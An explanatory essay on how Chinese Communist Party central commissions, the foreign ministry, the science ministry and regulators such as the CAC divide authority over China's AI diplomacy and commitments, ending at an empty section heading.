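# Communist Party Central Commissions and Who Decides China's AI Commitments

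## What are the Party's central commissions, and how do they stand above ministries?

A central commission of the Chinese Communist Party is a standing body of the Party's Central Committee that decides, deliberates on and coordinates policy in one field, such as foreign affairs, cyberspace or science, across all the ministries involved. Senior leaders sit on it while holding other posts, and a permanent staff, the commission office, does its daily work. The Party has used such bodies since at least the 1950s, and called them leading small groups for most of that time. Under Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, they have grown in number and rank and have taken over policy decisions the government once made.

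The commissions matter to AI diplomacy because the Chinese officials who attend the talks mostly come from other bodies. For the first US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing's list of participants named only one Party commission, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission (CFAC), alongside the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. This creates a problem for foreign governments, which Matt Sheehan described in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to China's AI bureaucracy that followed the May 2026 agreement to open a new dialogue. He wrote that the people best placed to engage with Americans often have little real power in the system, while more powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to engage. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely follow the internal politics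 and that parts of the guide are informed speculation.

### The Party, the cabinet and the ministry

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the Party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population. Its highest institution is the Central Committee, whose 205 members meet in full session at least once a year. Twenty-three of them form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body.

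On the state side, the premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, with four vice-premiers and a few state councillors below. Under them are 21 ministries, three commissions of ministerial rank, the central bank and an audit office. Despite its name, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is one of these three state commissions, not a Party one.

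The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), a report to the US Congress, describes a formal division in which the Party formulates policy and the State Council carries it out. In practice, the same few people hold the top posts in both. Premier Li Qiang is the Party's second-ranking official, and Ding Xuexiang, the most senior vice-premier, ranks sixth. This overlap makes it misleading to picture the Party as an outside force that overrules a separate government. But the Party is senior at every level. A provincial Party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor.

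The Party also works inside each ministry, through a Party group or Party committee. Under the Party constitution, a Party group ensures that the institution carries out Party policy, decides major matters there, and controls appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* (2021). Its head is the institution's Party secretary. The CPC Central Committee's regulations on these groups, *中共中央印发《中国共产党党组工作条例》* (2019), require each one to obey the Party organisation that approved its creation, which for a central ministry is the Central Committee. A ministry's leaders therefore answer both to the premier, through the State Council, and to the Party leadership, through the group.

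The Party's presence inside the ministries may matter more day to day than the commissions do. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) argues that Western analysts often misunderstand the Party's role in AI policy. In its account, the officials who write the rules are typically Party members who already follow the leadership's direction, and neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the specifics. But a Party group has authority only within its own ministry, and the paper names ten ministries and agencies that are regularly involved in AI.

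### Why disputes go up

Rank determines who may instruct whom in Chinese administration. A ministry can give orders to the bureaus beneath it. By long-standing convention, it cannot give binding orders to other ministries or to provinces, because their rank is equal to its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that a provincial Party secretary has the same rank as a minister.

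Ministries of equal rank can bargain when they disagree. Much AI regulation is made this way, with several ministries drafting a text together and all signing it, which secures each one's consent. When bargaining fails, someone senior to all of them has to decide, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission identifies central Party leaders as the ultimate arbiters. Political scientists call the wider pattern "fragmented authoritarianism", in which power looks centralised but ministries and localities each interpret the centre's decisions in their own way.

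Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology generally favour looser controls on AI, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, favours stricter ones. If the three disagreed over what China should offer in a negotiation, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), which conducts the diplomacy, would not have the rank to overrule any of them.

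A vice-premier could settle many such quarrels within the State Council, but has no authority as a state official over the Party's own departments or the armed forces, which serve the Party and take orders from its Central Military Commission. A question that involves censorship, export controls and military use therefore needs an arbiter with authority over all three. This is an inference from the structure, but it fits the leadership's stated aims. The English summary of a Central Committee decision on institutional reform, published by China's State Council (2018), includes among the goals coordinated action among the legislature, the government, the courts, enterprises and others "under the unified leadership of the CPC".

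### From leading groups to commissions

For most of the People's Republic's history, the arbiter was a leading small group, a committee of senior officials that the top leader could form for almost any purpose. Under Mao Zedong, the Central Committee set up a group of five, then of ten, to guide the 1955 campaign to "suppress counterrevolutionaries". As later leaders moved towards collective rule, the groups came to cover lasting policy areas, with different members of the Standing Committee in charge of each. Some were still formed for a single emergency, such as the pandemic response group the Central Committee set up in January 2020.

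The large change came in 2018. That February, the Central Committee made stronger Party leadership a primary task in every sector, including science and technology, cyberspace affairs and foreign affairs. A detailed plan followed in March, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2021). The plan turned the leading groups for reform, cybersecurity, finance and economics, and foreign affairs into commissions. The Party also created commissions for the rule of law and for auditing. China-US Focus' *The Remodeling of Chinese Policy-Making* (2018) counted eight commissions, these six plus the existing ones for national security and for military-civil fusion (the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the military). A reorganisation in March 2023 added more, including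 the Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC). CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* is an English translation of the 2023 plan.

Turning the four leading groups into commissions seems to have changed their standing and permanence more than their nature. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes commissions as higher in rank than leading groups, more formal, and better able to coordinate policy. The Congressional Research Service adds that the four groups had "operated in the shadows" and became high-profile bodies. The plan presents the upgrades as strengthening the Party's unified leadership over major work and makes the commissions responsible for design, coordination and implementation in their fields, but its paragraph on them lists no new powers. The same plan also created a new leading group, for education, and described it in much the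 same terms as the new commissions, so the Party evidently still saw a use for the older form.

A commission's authority comes largely from its members. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024) lists Xi as director of the reform commission and says the premier, the head of the national political advisory body and the first secretary of the Party's Secretariat have served as deputies. The military-civil fusion commission has a similar membership, plus the executive vice-premier. All of these people outrank ministers, so their joint decisions settle disputes that the ministers could not resolve themselves. Xi does not chair every commission. Ding Xuexiang chairs the CSTC, and Xi reportedly handed the cyberspace commission to Cai Qi, another Standing Committee member, in 2023.

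Outsiders give two explanations for why Xi built the system up. The first is that moving decisions into Party bodies helps him overcome ministries and local governments that pursue their own interests. The second, which the political scientist Victor Shih (2022) argued in testimony to the same US body, is that Xi set up and chaired powerful leading groups to get around possible vetoes by colleagues on the Standing Committee. Using a database of elite policy meetings compiled from official press reports, Shih found that Xi was chairing 80% of them by the end of his first five-year term. That figure predates the 2018 upgrade and covers only meetings that the press reported. Shih inferred Xi's motive from who chaired the meetings, and the two explanations can both be true.

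### Commission offices and double names

Leaders with several posts each don't have time to draft documents or call ministries about progress, so the commission office does this for them. Official descriptions of the job are brief. For the commission that controls the size and structure of public bodies, the 2018 plan describes the office's job only as "routine work". In practice, the office prepares meetings by collecting drafts and objections from the ministries and working out what is ready for the leaders to see. After the meetings, it checks whether each ministry has done what the commission decided. This gives the office some influence of its own, because it shapes the papers from which the leaders choose.

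The seniority of the staff suggests that the Party takes the work seriously. According to the Asia Society, the executive vice-premier heads the military-civil fusion commission's office, and an executive deputy of ministerial rank runs daily policy operations.

Some commissions have offices within the Central Committee's own apparatus, while others have theirs inside a ministry or agency. The 2018 plan put the office of the rule-of-law commission in the Ministry of Justice and that of the auditing commission in the National Audit Office. One reason is that the Communist Party of China's trial regulations on working organs, *中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）*, strictly limit new standing offices for coordinating bodies and bar the Party from setting up a separate one where an existing organ can take the lead. As a side effect, some of the host ministry's staff prepare papers for a body that can direct other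 ministries, although the host ministry remains equal to them in rank. The Asia Society expected MOST to gain influence in this way as host of the CSTC's office.

In a closer form of merger, known in Chinese as "one institution, two nameplates", one staff has both a Party name and a state name. The 2018 plan applied this to the school that trains senior officials, which is both the Central Party School and the National Academy of Governance. The Party's propaganda department also uses the name National Press and Publication Administration for external purposes. The case that matters for AI is the CAC, which is both a state regulator that writes and enforces binding rules and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Under the regulations on working organs, a Party organ that merges or shares offices with a state body stays under the Party committee's charge.

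### What the official name means

*Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, translates the Party's collective name for the commissions and similar groups as the Central Committee's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions". The duties in the 2018 plan give some specific meaning to each term.

Decision-making (*juece*) means setting the goals, priorities and broad division of responsibility in a field. The plan's term for this is "top-level design", a favourite of Xi's, by which the leadership means setting policy at the centre so that ministries and provinces carry it out uniformly. Deliberating (*yishi*, literally "discussing business") means reviewing proposals and reports. The auditing commission, for example, reviews reform plans for the audit system and the yearly audit report on the central budget.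 Coordinating (*xietiao*) means getting ministries to act together and settling their disputes, which is necessary because they are equal in rank. The education group's duties include "coordinating on and resolving major problems" in its field.

The balance between the three is harder to establish than their meaning. When the Politburo reviewed work rules for these bodies in June 2025, it told them to concentrate on "planning, discussing, and oversight of major tasks" and to avoid taking over the functions of others, which suggests a narrower job than "decision-making" implies. The Politburo and its Standing Committee remain above the commissions. Because the same leaders sit at both levels, outsiders often cannot tell in which capacity they made a decision.

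### What outsiders can see

The Party publishes the plans that create commissions, along with their main duties, and usually discloses the names of the chair and deputies. It also releases accounts of some meetings, which outsiders call readouts. China Daily (2018) covered the reform commission's first meeting under its new title, in March 2018. It named Xi as director and listed Li Keqiang, then premier, and Wang Huning among the deputies. It also reported Xi's remark that the Party's leadership over reform needed strengthening because the tasks had become harder.

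Beyond that, the public record is limited. Full rosters are often missing. The Asia Society calls the reform commission's current membership "unclear" and says it probably includes around 20 leaders of deputy national rank. The Party does not publish minutes, and it discloses agendas only in part, if at all. Xinhua's account of the June 2025 Politburo meeting describes one item of business, a set of new rules, and ends with "Some other matters were also discussed at the meeting." Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, wrote that the meaning of the rules was not clear. Bishop expected some readers to see them as a check on Xi's power, but thought it likelier that they were another means for Xi to get decisions carried out.

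Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT's debut, the top leadership apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. The leadership never made the assignment formal or public. Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group for this purpose. The public sign of the change is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of China's key AI regulations since mid-2023.

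## What does the Central Foreign Affairs Commission control in AI diplomacy?

The CFAC has authority over China's foreign policy, including whatever Beijing offers or accepts on AI abroad. It has less authority over the domestic agencies that would have to carry out an AI agreement. The NDRC, the CAC, the science ministry and the industry ministry do not seem to be members, and other senior leaders oversee most of their AI work. The foreign ministry, which conducts most of the talks, cannot direct those agencies.

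### From advisory group to commission

The Party first set up a foreign affairs group in 1958, lost it in the Cultural Revolution and revived it in 1981. *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs* (Wu, 2021) attributes the revival to Premier Zhao Ziyang's wish to have Li Xiannian, a colleague on the Politburo Standing Committee, take charge of foreign relations. Li held no state post, and the new leading small group gave him a position from which to lead. Ji Pengfei, a veteran diplomat, ran the group's daily work and organised its office, which then belonged to the State Council.

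The office was small and mainly gave advice. For years its directors held only the rank of deputy minister. Its role began to grow after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, when China's leaders wanted secret contacts with the White House. The office was more convenient for this than the MFA, a formal state body that had to show the outside world some openness. Liu Huaqiu, a deputy foreign minister who also worked in the office, became the secret liaison and was promoted to director in 1994.

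In 1998 Jiang Zemin closed the State Council office and re-created it inside the Party. Dai Bingguo, its director from 2005, became a state councillor in 2007, which put the head of the office above the foreign minister for the first time. Dai's successor, Yang Jiechi, joined the Politburo. In 2018 Xi turned the leading group into the CFAC, and the following year the Central Committee declared that the main power over diplomacy rests with the Party centre.

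Analysts disagree about what the 2018 change from "leading group" to "commission" did. Wu describes the commission and its office as the decision-making centre of Chinese foreign affairs. By contrast, Sun (2022), in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security Review Commission*, thinks the old title suggested that several leaders led together, while the new one stresses consultation, coordination and carrying out Xi's decisions. Cabestan (2022), in *Jean Pierre Cabestan Statement for the Record*, calls the commission the Party's most important foreign policy body but says its office holds the real decision-making power.

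All three accounts put Xi at the top and give the office a large role. They differ mainly on how much the commission itself decides. The South China Morning Post's *How does China formulate its foreign policy*, written when the CFAC was still a leading group, said it met only when a major issue required it and that the Standing Committee had the final say.

### Members and office

Xi chairs the CFAC and Premier Li Qiang is the deputy. Sun's January 2022 list of members includes the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, commerce, state security and public security. It also includes the Party's propaganda and international liaison departments, the State Council Information Office, and the offices for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and overseas Chinese.

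That membership suits diplomacy, intelligence and foreign propaganda but is a poor match for AI. The commerce ministry has a direct interest in AI through export controls, and the police and intelligence services have one through cybersecurity. But the agencies that regulate AI models, plan computing infrastructure, fund research or set industrial standards are not on the list. Sun's list predates the leadership change at the October 2022 Party congress, so the membership may have changed since.

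Agencies without a seat on the commission can still give their views, because the commission's office also consults non-members. According to Sun, agencies send the office reports and recommendations on an issue. The office discusses the issue with the agencies involved, tries to combine their views into one recommendation, and presents it to the top leader. The director can settle procedural and less important questions without going higher.

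Sun quotes insiders who explained in 2011 at what level questions were decided. Most procedural matters stayed within the ministries. Dai Bingguo and the office decided much of what reached them, and passed a question to Hu Jintao, then the top leader, only when Dai could not decide it with certainty. Hu took a question to the Standing Committee only when he could not decide it alone. Sun doubts that this last step still works as a check, because it is hard to imagine Standing Committee members challenging a decision by Xi. The earlier steps probably matter more for AI talks, because they let the office settle a question or hold it back before any senior leader has seen it.

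### Wang Yi's two jobs

Wang Yi runs this office and is also foreign minister, a combination that came about by accident. He had left the ministry for the more senior Party post only seven months before the leadership removed Qin Gang as foreign minister in July 2023 and reappointed Wang (Catterall, 2023).

Wang still held both posts in November 2026. On 13 November, he met South Korea's foreign minister in his role as foreign minister, and American delegates to a dialogue between political parties as director of the Party office, according to the Xinhua report *王毅分别同韩国外长赵显、出席2026中美政党对话美方代表会谈会见* (董 and 邵, 2026). In August, he had also used the Party title to meet South Korea's national security adviser, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Strategic Dialogue with ROK National Security Adviser Wi Sung-lac* (2026). The title he uses seems to depend on the visitor's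 rank and role, so it is weak evidence of which institution decided the policy under discussion.

For most of the decade before 2023, Yang ran the office and Wang ran the ministry, so a proposal from the MFA had to satisfy a second senior diplomat before it reached Xi. Now one person heads both the ministry that makes the proposal and the office that reviews it. This probably speeds up the process, and it gives the ministry representation in the Politburo. It may also make the office seem less impartial when the MFA disagrees with another agency, such as the CAC. These are inferences from the structure, since neither body publishes its papers.

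Wang's personal rank does not extend to his subordinates, so a department head who leads a delegation is still an official of one ministry among many, however senior the minister is.

### What the Foreign Relations Law gives the Party

In June 2023 China's legislature wrote the Party's control of foreign policy into state law. Article 5 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (Xinhua, 2023, official English text) places the conduct of foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". Article 9 makes "the central leading body for foreign affairs" responsible for "policy making, deliberation and coordination" in this area. It "considers and formulates the State's foreign relations strategy and related major principles and policies", guides how others carry them out, and supervises the results.

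The article does not name the CFAC, but its description fits the CFAC better than any other body. The three functions it describes, policy making, deliberation and coordination, also appear in the Party's collective name for its commissions. The law therefore gave legal form to an arrangement that had existed since at least 2018.

The MFA's role is narrower. Under Article 14 it "conducts foreign affairs in accordance with the law" and handles the diplomatic exchanges of Party and state leaders. It also guides, coordinates and manages the international exchanges of other departments and local governments. This gives it a say over other ministries' contacts with foreigners, but no power over the domestic policies they discuss. Other departments may conduct exchanges within their own fields, so the science ministry or the CAC can hold its own AI talks. Two further articles empower the State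 Council to conclude treaties and put the Central Military Commission in charge of military exchanges.

The CFAC's role under Article 9 covers strategy and "major" policies, but "major" is undefined and AI does not appear in the law. An offer to the United States on the most capable AI models would almost certainly count as major, but a meeting of technical experts on testing standards might not. Someone, most likely in the ministries or the office, has to decide whether a matter is major.

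### How AI passes through the foreign ministry

Inside the MFA, the Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy, and Sheehan notes that its chief has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The current chief is Sun Xiaobo. The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs handles relations with the United States and led the Chinese side at Geneva in 2024.

The official job description of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' arms control department does not include AI. It covers arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control, and global and regional security, as well as organising negotiations on the relevant treaties. But the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page is in the department's section of the website, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, outer space and information security. The ministry had already grouped cyber policy with the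 department's work in a similar way. Its list of the department's activities includes those of Wang Lei, who was coordinator for cyber affairs in 2024.

The diplomats who handle military AI for China are disarmament specialists. In June 2026, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs presented its position at the United Nations, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This gives some support to the view that Beijing sees AI as a kind of weapon, to be handled through treaties and limits.

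However, most of the department's AI work appears to be non-military. Only one of the seven documents on its AI page has a title about military uses. The others cover ethics, development, help for poorer countries and global governance, including the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. Sun Xiaobo's public appearances fit the same pattern. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends the Convening* (2026) describes a speech in Xi'an in which Sun praised a recent address by Xi and repeated China's support for the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance.

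The department more likely handles AI because it has the right skills. Its staff negotiate international texts on dangerous technologies, know the UN system, and were already dealing with cyber policy. Assigning AI to them suggests that Beijing treats it as a matter of international rules with a security side, but not necessarily that Beijing wants arms control for AI.

The choice of department can vary, as talks with Britain and the United States show. In May 2025 Sun Xiaobo co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain in Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC as the other Chinese participants. The same four bodies had joined the US talks in Geneva a year earlier. But Yang Tao, head of the North American and Oceanian department, chaired those talks,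 and the CFAC's office also attended, according to a translation of the Chinese account by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Much the same agencies attended both sets of talks, but Beijing put its AI specialists in charge of the talks with Britain and its America specialists in charge of those with the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes this as a sign that China saw the Geneva talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had earlier used talks on climate. If so, holding the meeting was part of the purpose, results on AI mattered less, and disputes over other issues could disrupt the AI talks. However, the comparison rests on one meeting with each country, and Beijing may simply give its America specialists any sensitive matter involving the United States.

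Sheehan would see a move to the arms control department as an improvement for future US talks, because it would bring in the people who work on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more cautious. It agrees that which office each government puts in charge of the dialogue will show how that government understands the problem. But it says an arms control approach may not work if the talks cover how companies test and release frontier models, the most capable AI systems, because so much commercial interest is at stake.

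### What the ministry cannot do

Whichever department leads, the MFA's powers are limited. According to the Asia Society, the ministry can set out broad principles on safety, sovereignty and global governance. It lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the institutions that run AI in China, including the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the military.

Wang's remarks on AI in October 2026 illustrate what the ministry can do. Wang told the American businessman John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and control AI well together. Wang added that AI should stay under human control and that the two countries should discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't specify the rules, the systems they would cover, or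 the Chinese agency that would enforce them.

The ministry was equally careful about terminology. After Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, American officials began to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Asked about this, a ministry spokesperson said China took the US position seriously and respected its choice of term, Xinhua reported. The reply avoided a quarrel without adopting the American term.

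Equal rank is a bigger problem for the MFA than for other ministries because the MFA has to make commitments that others would carry out. Wang's Politburo seat gives him only limited leverage. The Asia Society's guide to Chinese officials places Cai Qi above the CAC and Ding Xuexiang above the NDRC, and both outrank Wang because they sit on the Standing Committee. Zhang Guoqing, who oversees the industry ministry, is a Politburo member like Wang. If one of these agencies objects to a proposal, Wang cannot use seniority to overrule it.

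The NDRC has large influence over investment, and the science ministry funds research, so other agencies have reasons to stay on good terms with them. The MFA has no AI programme to fund. It can tell an agency that a concession would please a foreign government, but this may not matter much to officials whose superiors judge them on growth, security or control of information.

The ministry relies on outsiders for technical matters. The Asia Society points to a Tsinghua University institute on international AI governance, whose founding dean is the policy scholar Xue Lan and whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Such advisers can help draft a position, but they do not give the ministry its own staff to judge whether a particular model is dangerous or whether a test the other side proposes would reveal the danger.

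The Asia Society's assessment of who holds which powers is a judgement, but the law and the ranking system support most of it. The MFA is not alone in its technical weakness. The same analysis finds that no Chinese agency has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and clear authority over them, and that the United States has a similar gap. Replacing the diplomats with officials from another ministry would bring more knowledge or more power, but probably not enough of both.

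### What the commission can fix

Washington might propose that both countries test whether their most capable AI models could help someone make biological weapons before releasing those models, and that they share their testing methods. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs could welcome the aim, but it could not promise that Chinese companies would run the tests or decide how much to reveal about the results.

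The CFAC could help with part of this. Its office could ask the agencies concerned for their views, press them towards a common position, and send the result to Xi. A ministry that could safely ignore the MFA would find it much harder to refuse a position Xi had approved. Because the commission has a duty to supervise implementation, its office would also have grounds to ask, months later, whether the agencies had done what China promised. This is how the system should work on paper. The CFAC rarely publicises its meetings, and the clearest public sign of its role in AI talks is that its office was present at Geneva.

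The contents of the testing rule would fall outside the CFAC's responsibilities. The CAC, which would probably write the rule, answers to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CSTC and its office in the science ministry are responsible for research priorities. The CFAC can decide that China will make a promise, but other bodies would have to turn it into requirements for companies, and they could do so slowly or narrowly.

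Security concerns limit the CFAC more strictly. Sun notes that the National Security Commission, another Party body that Xi chairs, has more senior members than the CFAC. It treats both foreign and domestic questions as security matters, which Sun argues leaves little room for compromise. Its members could easily see a plan to share testing methods as a way of showing a rival where Chinese systems are weak.

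The CFAC's authority over military AI is more contested. Wu argues that because the Party commands the armed forces, the CFAC's office also commands their dealings with foreigners. The defence ministry has a seat on the CFAC, which gives the commission a way to coordinate with the armed forces. But the Foreign Relations Law assigns military exchanges to the Central Military Commission, and the CFAC has no evident control over how the armed forces develop or use AI.

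Xi chairs the military and national security commissions as well as the CFAC, so he could overrule all of them. The CFAC's most useful power may be that its office can bring a dispute to him and recommend a decision. Even with Xi's approval, someone with technical expertise would still have to work out what the tests should measure and whether a Chinese laboratory could run them. Neither the commission nor the diplomats who prepare its papers can do that.

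## What did the 2023 reform give the Central Science and Technology Commission, and what did it leave the science ministry?

The March 2023 reform moved national strategy for science and technology from the State Council to the Central Science and Technology Commission. It also gave the commission wide powers over research priorities, laboratories and public research money, but no explicit role in AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology still advises China's leaders on where science is heading, but now does so for the commission. The ministry has since become less influential in writing AI rules.

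### The commission's powers

State Councillor Xiao Jie gave the official reason for the reform when he presented the Communist Party of China's plan to the legislature on 7 March 2023. He said China faced fierce technological competition and attempts from abroad to hold it back, so it had to straighten out who led and managed science and pool its strength to master core technologies.

The full plan came out nine days later. In CSET's translation, it gives the CSTC six tasks:

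- coordinating reform of the science system and the building of a "national innovation system"
- studying and deliberating on the main national strategies, plans and policies for science and technology
- coordinating the solution of major strategic problems in the field
- determining the state's strategic research tasks and major projects
- coordinating the layout of national laboratories and similar "strategic" forces
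- coordinating the integration of military and civilian technology.

"Determine" is the strongest verb in the list, and it applies only to research tasks and projects. The list does not mention AI, the regulation of companies or negotiations with foreign governments. The CSTC could clearly tell national laboratories to work on the safety of AI models. To approve a rule that binds AI companies, it would have to rely on its vaguer power to deliberate on major policies.

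The 2023 reform abolished four leading groups when it created the CSTC. The most senior was the State Science and Technology Leading Group, which Premier Li Keqiang had chaired since 2018. Another, founded in 2012, designed reforms of the research system. Liu He, a vice-premier close to Xi, had chaired it since 2018. A third handled the long-term science plan, which the government has never published. These three belonged to the State Council, while the fourth, for building national laboratories, was already a Party body.

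Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, describe the CSTC as an upgrade on the old arrangement in three ways. It is a commission, whereas its predecessors were leading groups, it belongs to the Party, and it combines the work of several bodies. It can also issue authoritative documents in its own name. Naughton and colleagues conclude that the State Council is no longer the main designer of science policy.

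Naughton and colleagues count three earlier times when China created a powerful body of this kind, each after a foreign shock. It set up the first in the early 1960s after the split with the Soviet Union, the second after the sanctions of 1989, and the third after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The first, under Premier Zhou Enlai, coordinated 26 ministries and 900 other entities to build nuclear weapons and missiles. Those bodies had a few military goals and one customer, whereas the CSTC has to steer a far larger research system in which many of the important actors are companies. The earlier successes are therefore a poor guide to how well the CSTC will work.

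The plan also put two expert committees under the CSTC. The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, a secretive group that the Party convened in 2019 to advise top leaders, kept its role and now reports to the CSTC. The plan demoted the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission from a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council to a committee of academic and professional experts. The ethics commission presumably now has to persuade the CSTC or a ministry to adopt any rule it wants on AI research.

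It is unclear how far the CSTC's military role extends. Naughton and colleagues expected it to represent mainly civilian interests and to leave military matters to the military-civil fusion commission and the weapons group founded in 1999. An anonymous source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* (2023) thought the CSTC might even supervise the armed forces' own science and technology commission. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) still listed the CSTC's authority over military science among the unknowns.

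### What the ministry lost and kept

The Communist Party of China's plan rebuilt MOST at the same time, and moved these functions and agencies elsewhere:

| What MOST gave up | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Plans for high-tech industry; guidance of high-tech zones, technology markets and brokers | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Plans for farm and rural technology; the rural technology centre | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
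| Plans for technology in social development | NDRC, environment ministry, National Health Commission and others |
| The biotechnology centre | National Health Commission |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
| The High-Tech R&D Centre and the Agenda 21 centre, which manage research projects | National Natural Science Foundation |

The high-tech zones were probably the science ministry's most serious loss. In 2020 there were 169 zones, and according to Naughton and colleagues they produced 13.3% of China's GDP, while their companies accounted for 49% of all business spending on research. The ministry directed the zones without owning them, and the people who ran them had good reason to please it. Some accounts described the transfer as still contested in mid-2023. With the zones, the ministry probably also lost much of its regular contact with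 technology companies, which matters in a field like AI because companies do so much of the work.

MOST gave up direct control of four project-management centres, but most of their money went to a body that the ministry still administers. The centres had combined science budgets of about 24 billion yuan in 2022, according to Naughton and colleagues. Nearly 19 billion of this belonged to the two centres that went to the National Natural Science Foundation, which remains under MOST.

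The ministry kept basic research, national laboratories, major national projects, the system for moving discoveries into use, research integrity and science prizes, among other things. It also kept international scientific cooperation, so it has its own reason to deal with foreign governments. The plan assigned it more planning, coordination and inspection.

It also told MOST to improve what the leadership calls the "new-style whole-of-nation system", in which the government names a target, most often a specific product, and puts one organisation in charge of a consortium that must deliver it. Naughton and colleagues describe a consortium for gallium nitride microwave devices, a type of advanced semiconductor. A state electronics group dominated the 21-member consortium, and only two of its 11 companies were private. The method suits products that China needs to replace because of foreign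 sanctions, but some Chinese experts doubted that it suited every field. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University argued in 2023 that companies were already driving AI applications and that policy should protect that role.

The official case for shrinking MOST was that it had been both running research programmes and judging them. Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) reported that under the reform, MOST would stop evaluating and managing individual projects and would instead supervise the specialist agencies that do so. A 2018 reorganisation had already tried to separate the two jobs. Naughton and colleagues think it failed because officials kept interfering in funding to support favoured projects and researchers. The biologist Rao Yi, who had proposed similar changes in *Nature* in 2004, treated the 2023 reform as a vindication.

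Trivium China's *Hush, hush, hurry hurry sci-tech come to Xi* (2023) took a harsher view, inferring that the Party did not trust MOST to carry out Xi's plans and that corruption there had got out of hand. It based this on MOST's reports of its internal meetings, where the ministry began in mid-2023 to dwell on the poor quality and weak political alignment of its staff, and on bad long-term planning. This is a lot to read into formulaic notices, but the reform itself suggests some dissatisfaction, since the leadership would probably not have moved so much out of a ministry it thought was doing well.

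### Why a smaller ministry can have more influence

MOST had housed the office of Li Keqiang's leading group since 2018. The 2023 reform did not raise the ministry's rank, but it put more authority behind the coordinating office it hosted. Qian (2023), in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*, describes the CSTC as reporting directly to the Politburo and having jurisdiction over MOST. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) argues that other agencies will now read anything MOST issues as the wish of the Politburo Standing Committee.

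The National Key R&D Projects, a large centrally funded programme managed by several ministries, show how this can work. MOST runs fewer of these projects than before, but it has more say over those run by other ministries. According to MacroPolo, the CSTC used MOST to make the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt new guidelines that stress its oversight of the projects. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules to keep its projects eligible for funding. Goodrich found that ministries now send the CSTC's office a report on their projects twice a year, and that the office reviews the programme with the finance ministry.

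By giving up its own programmes, MOST may have made this easier for other ministries to accept. While it ran research in farming and medicine, the ministries for those fields could see it as a competitor for the same money. But MOST now depends more on the CSTC, and would have less of its own to bargain with if the commission's chair lost influence or interest.

MOST still belongs to the State Council as well, but both lines of authority run through Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the CSTC and oversees science as executive vice-premier. That would make it hard for MOST to play the Party and the cabinet against each other, and just as hard for an outsider to tell which of them had given MOST an instruction.

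People in China have told Sheehan that since the reform MOST is supposed to be "the OSTP of China". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president on science and helps coordinate research across federal agencies, but it does not regulate companies or run large grant programmes. MOST's staff seem to mean by this that their main job is now to advise and plan for the leadership, while other ministries deal with particular industries.

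Sheehan is unsure how closely MOST parallels OSTP, because MOST is more directly involved in allocating money. MacroPolo also compares the two, but calls MOST "a more powerful OSTP", with the CSTC setting the agenda at the level of the White House. Both qualifications seem right, but the comparison is still a useful guide to what a MOST official could do in AI talks. The official is well placed to pass a warning about the direction of AI up to China's leaders, and Sheehan recommends that the United States use the ministry for this purpose. But the official could not promise that the CAC would change its rules.

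### The commission in operation

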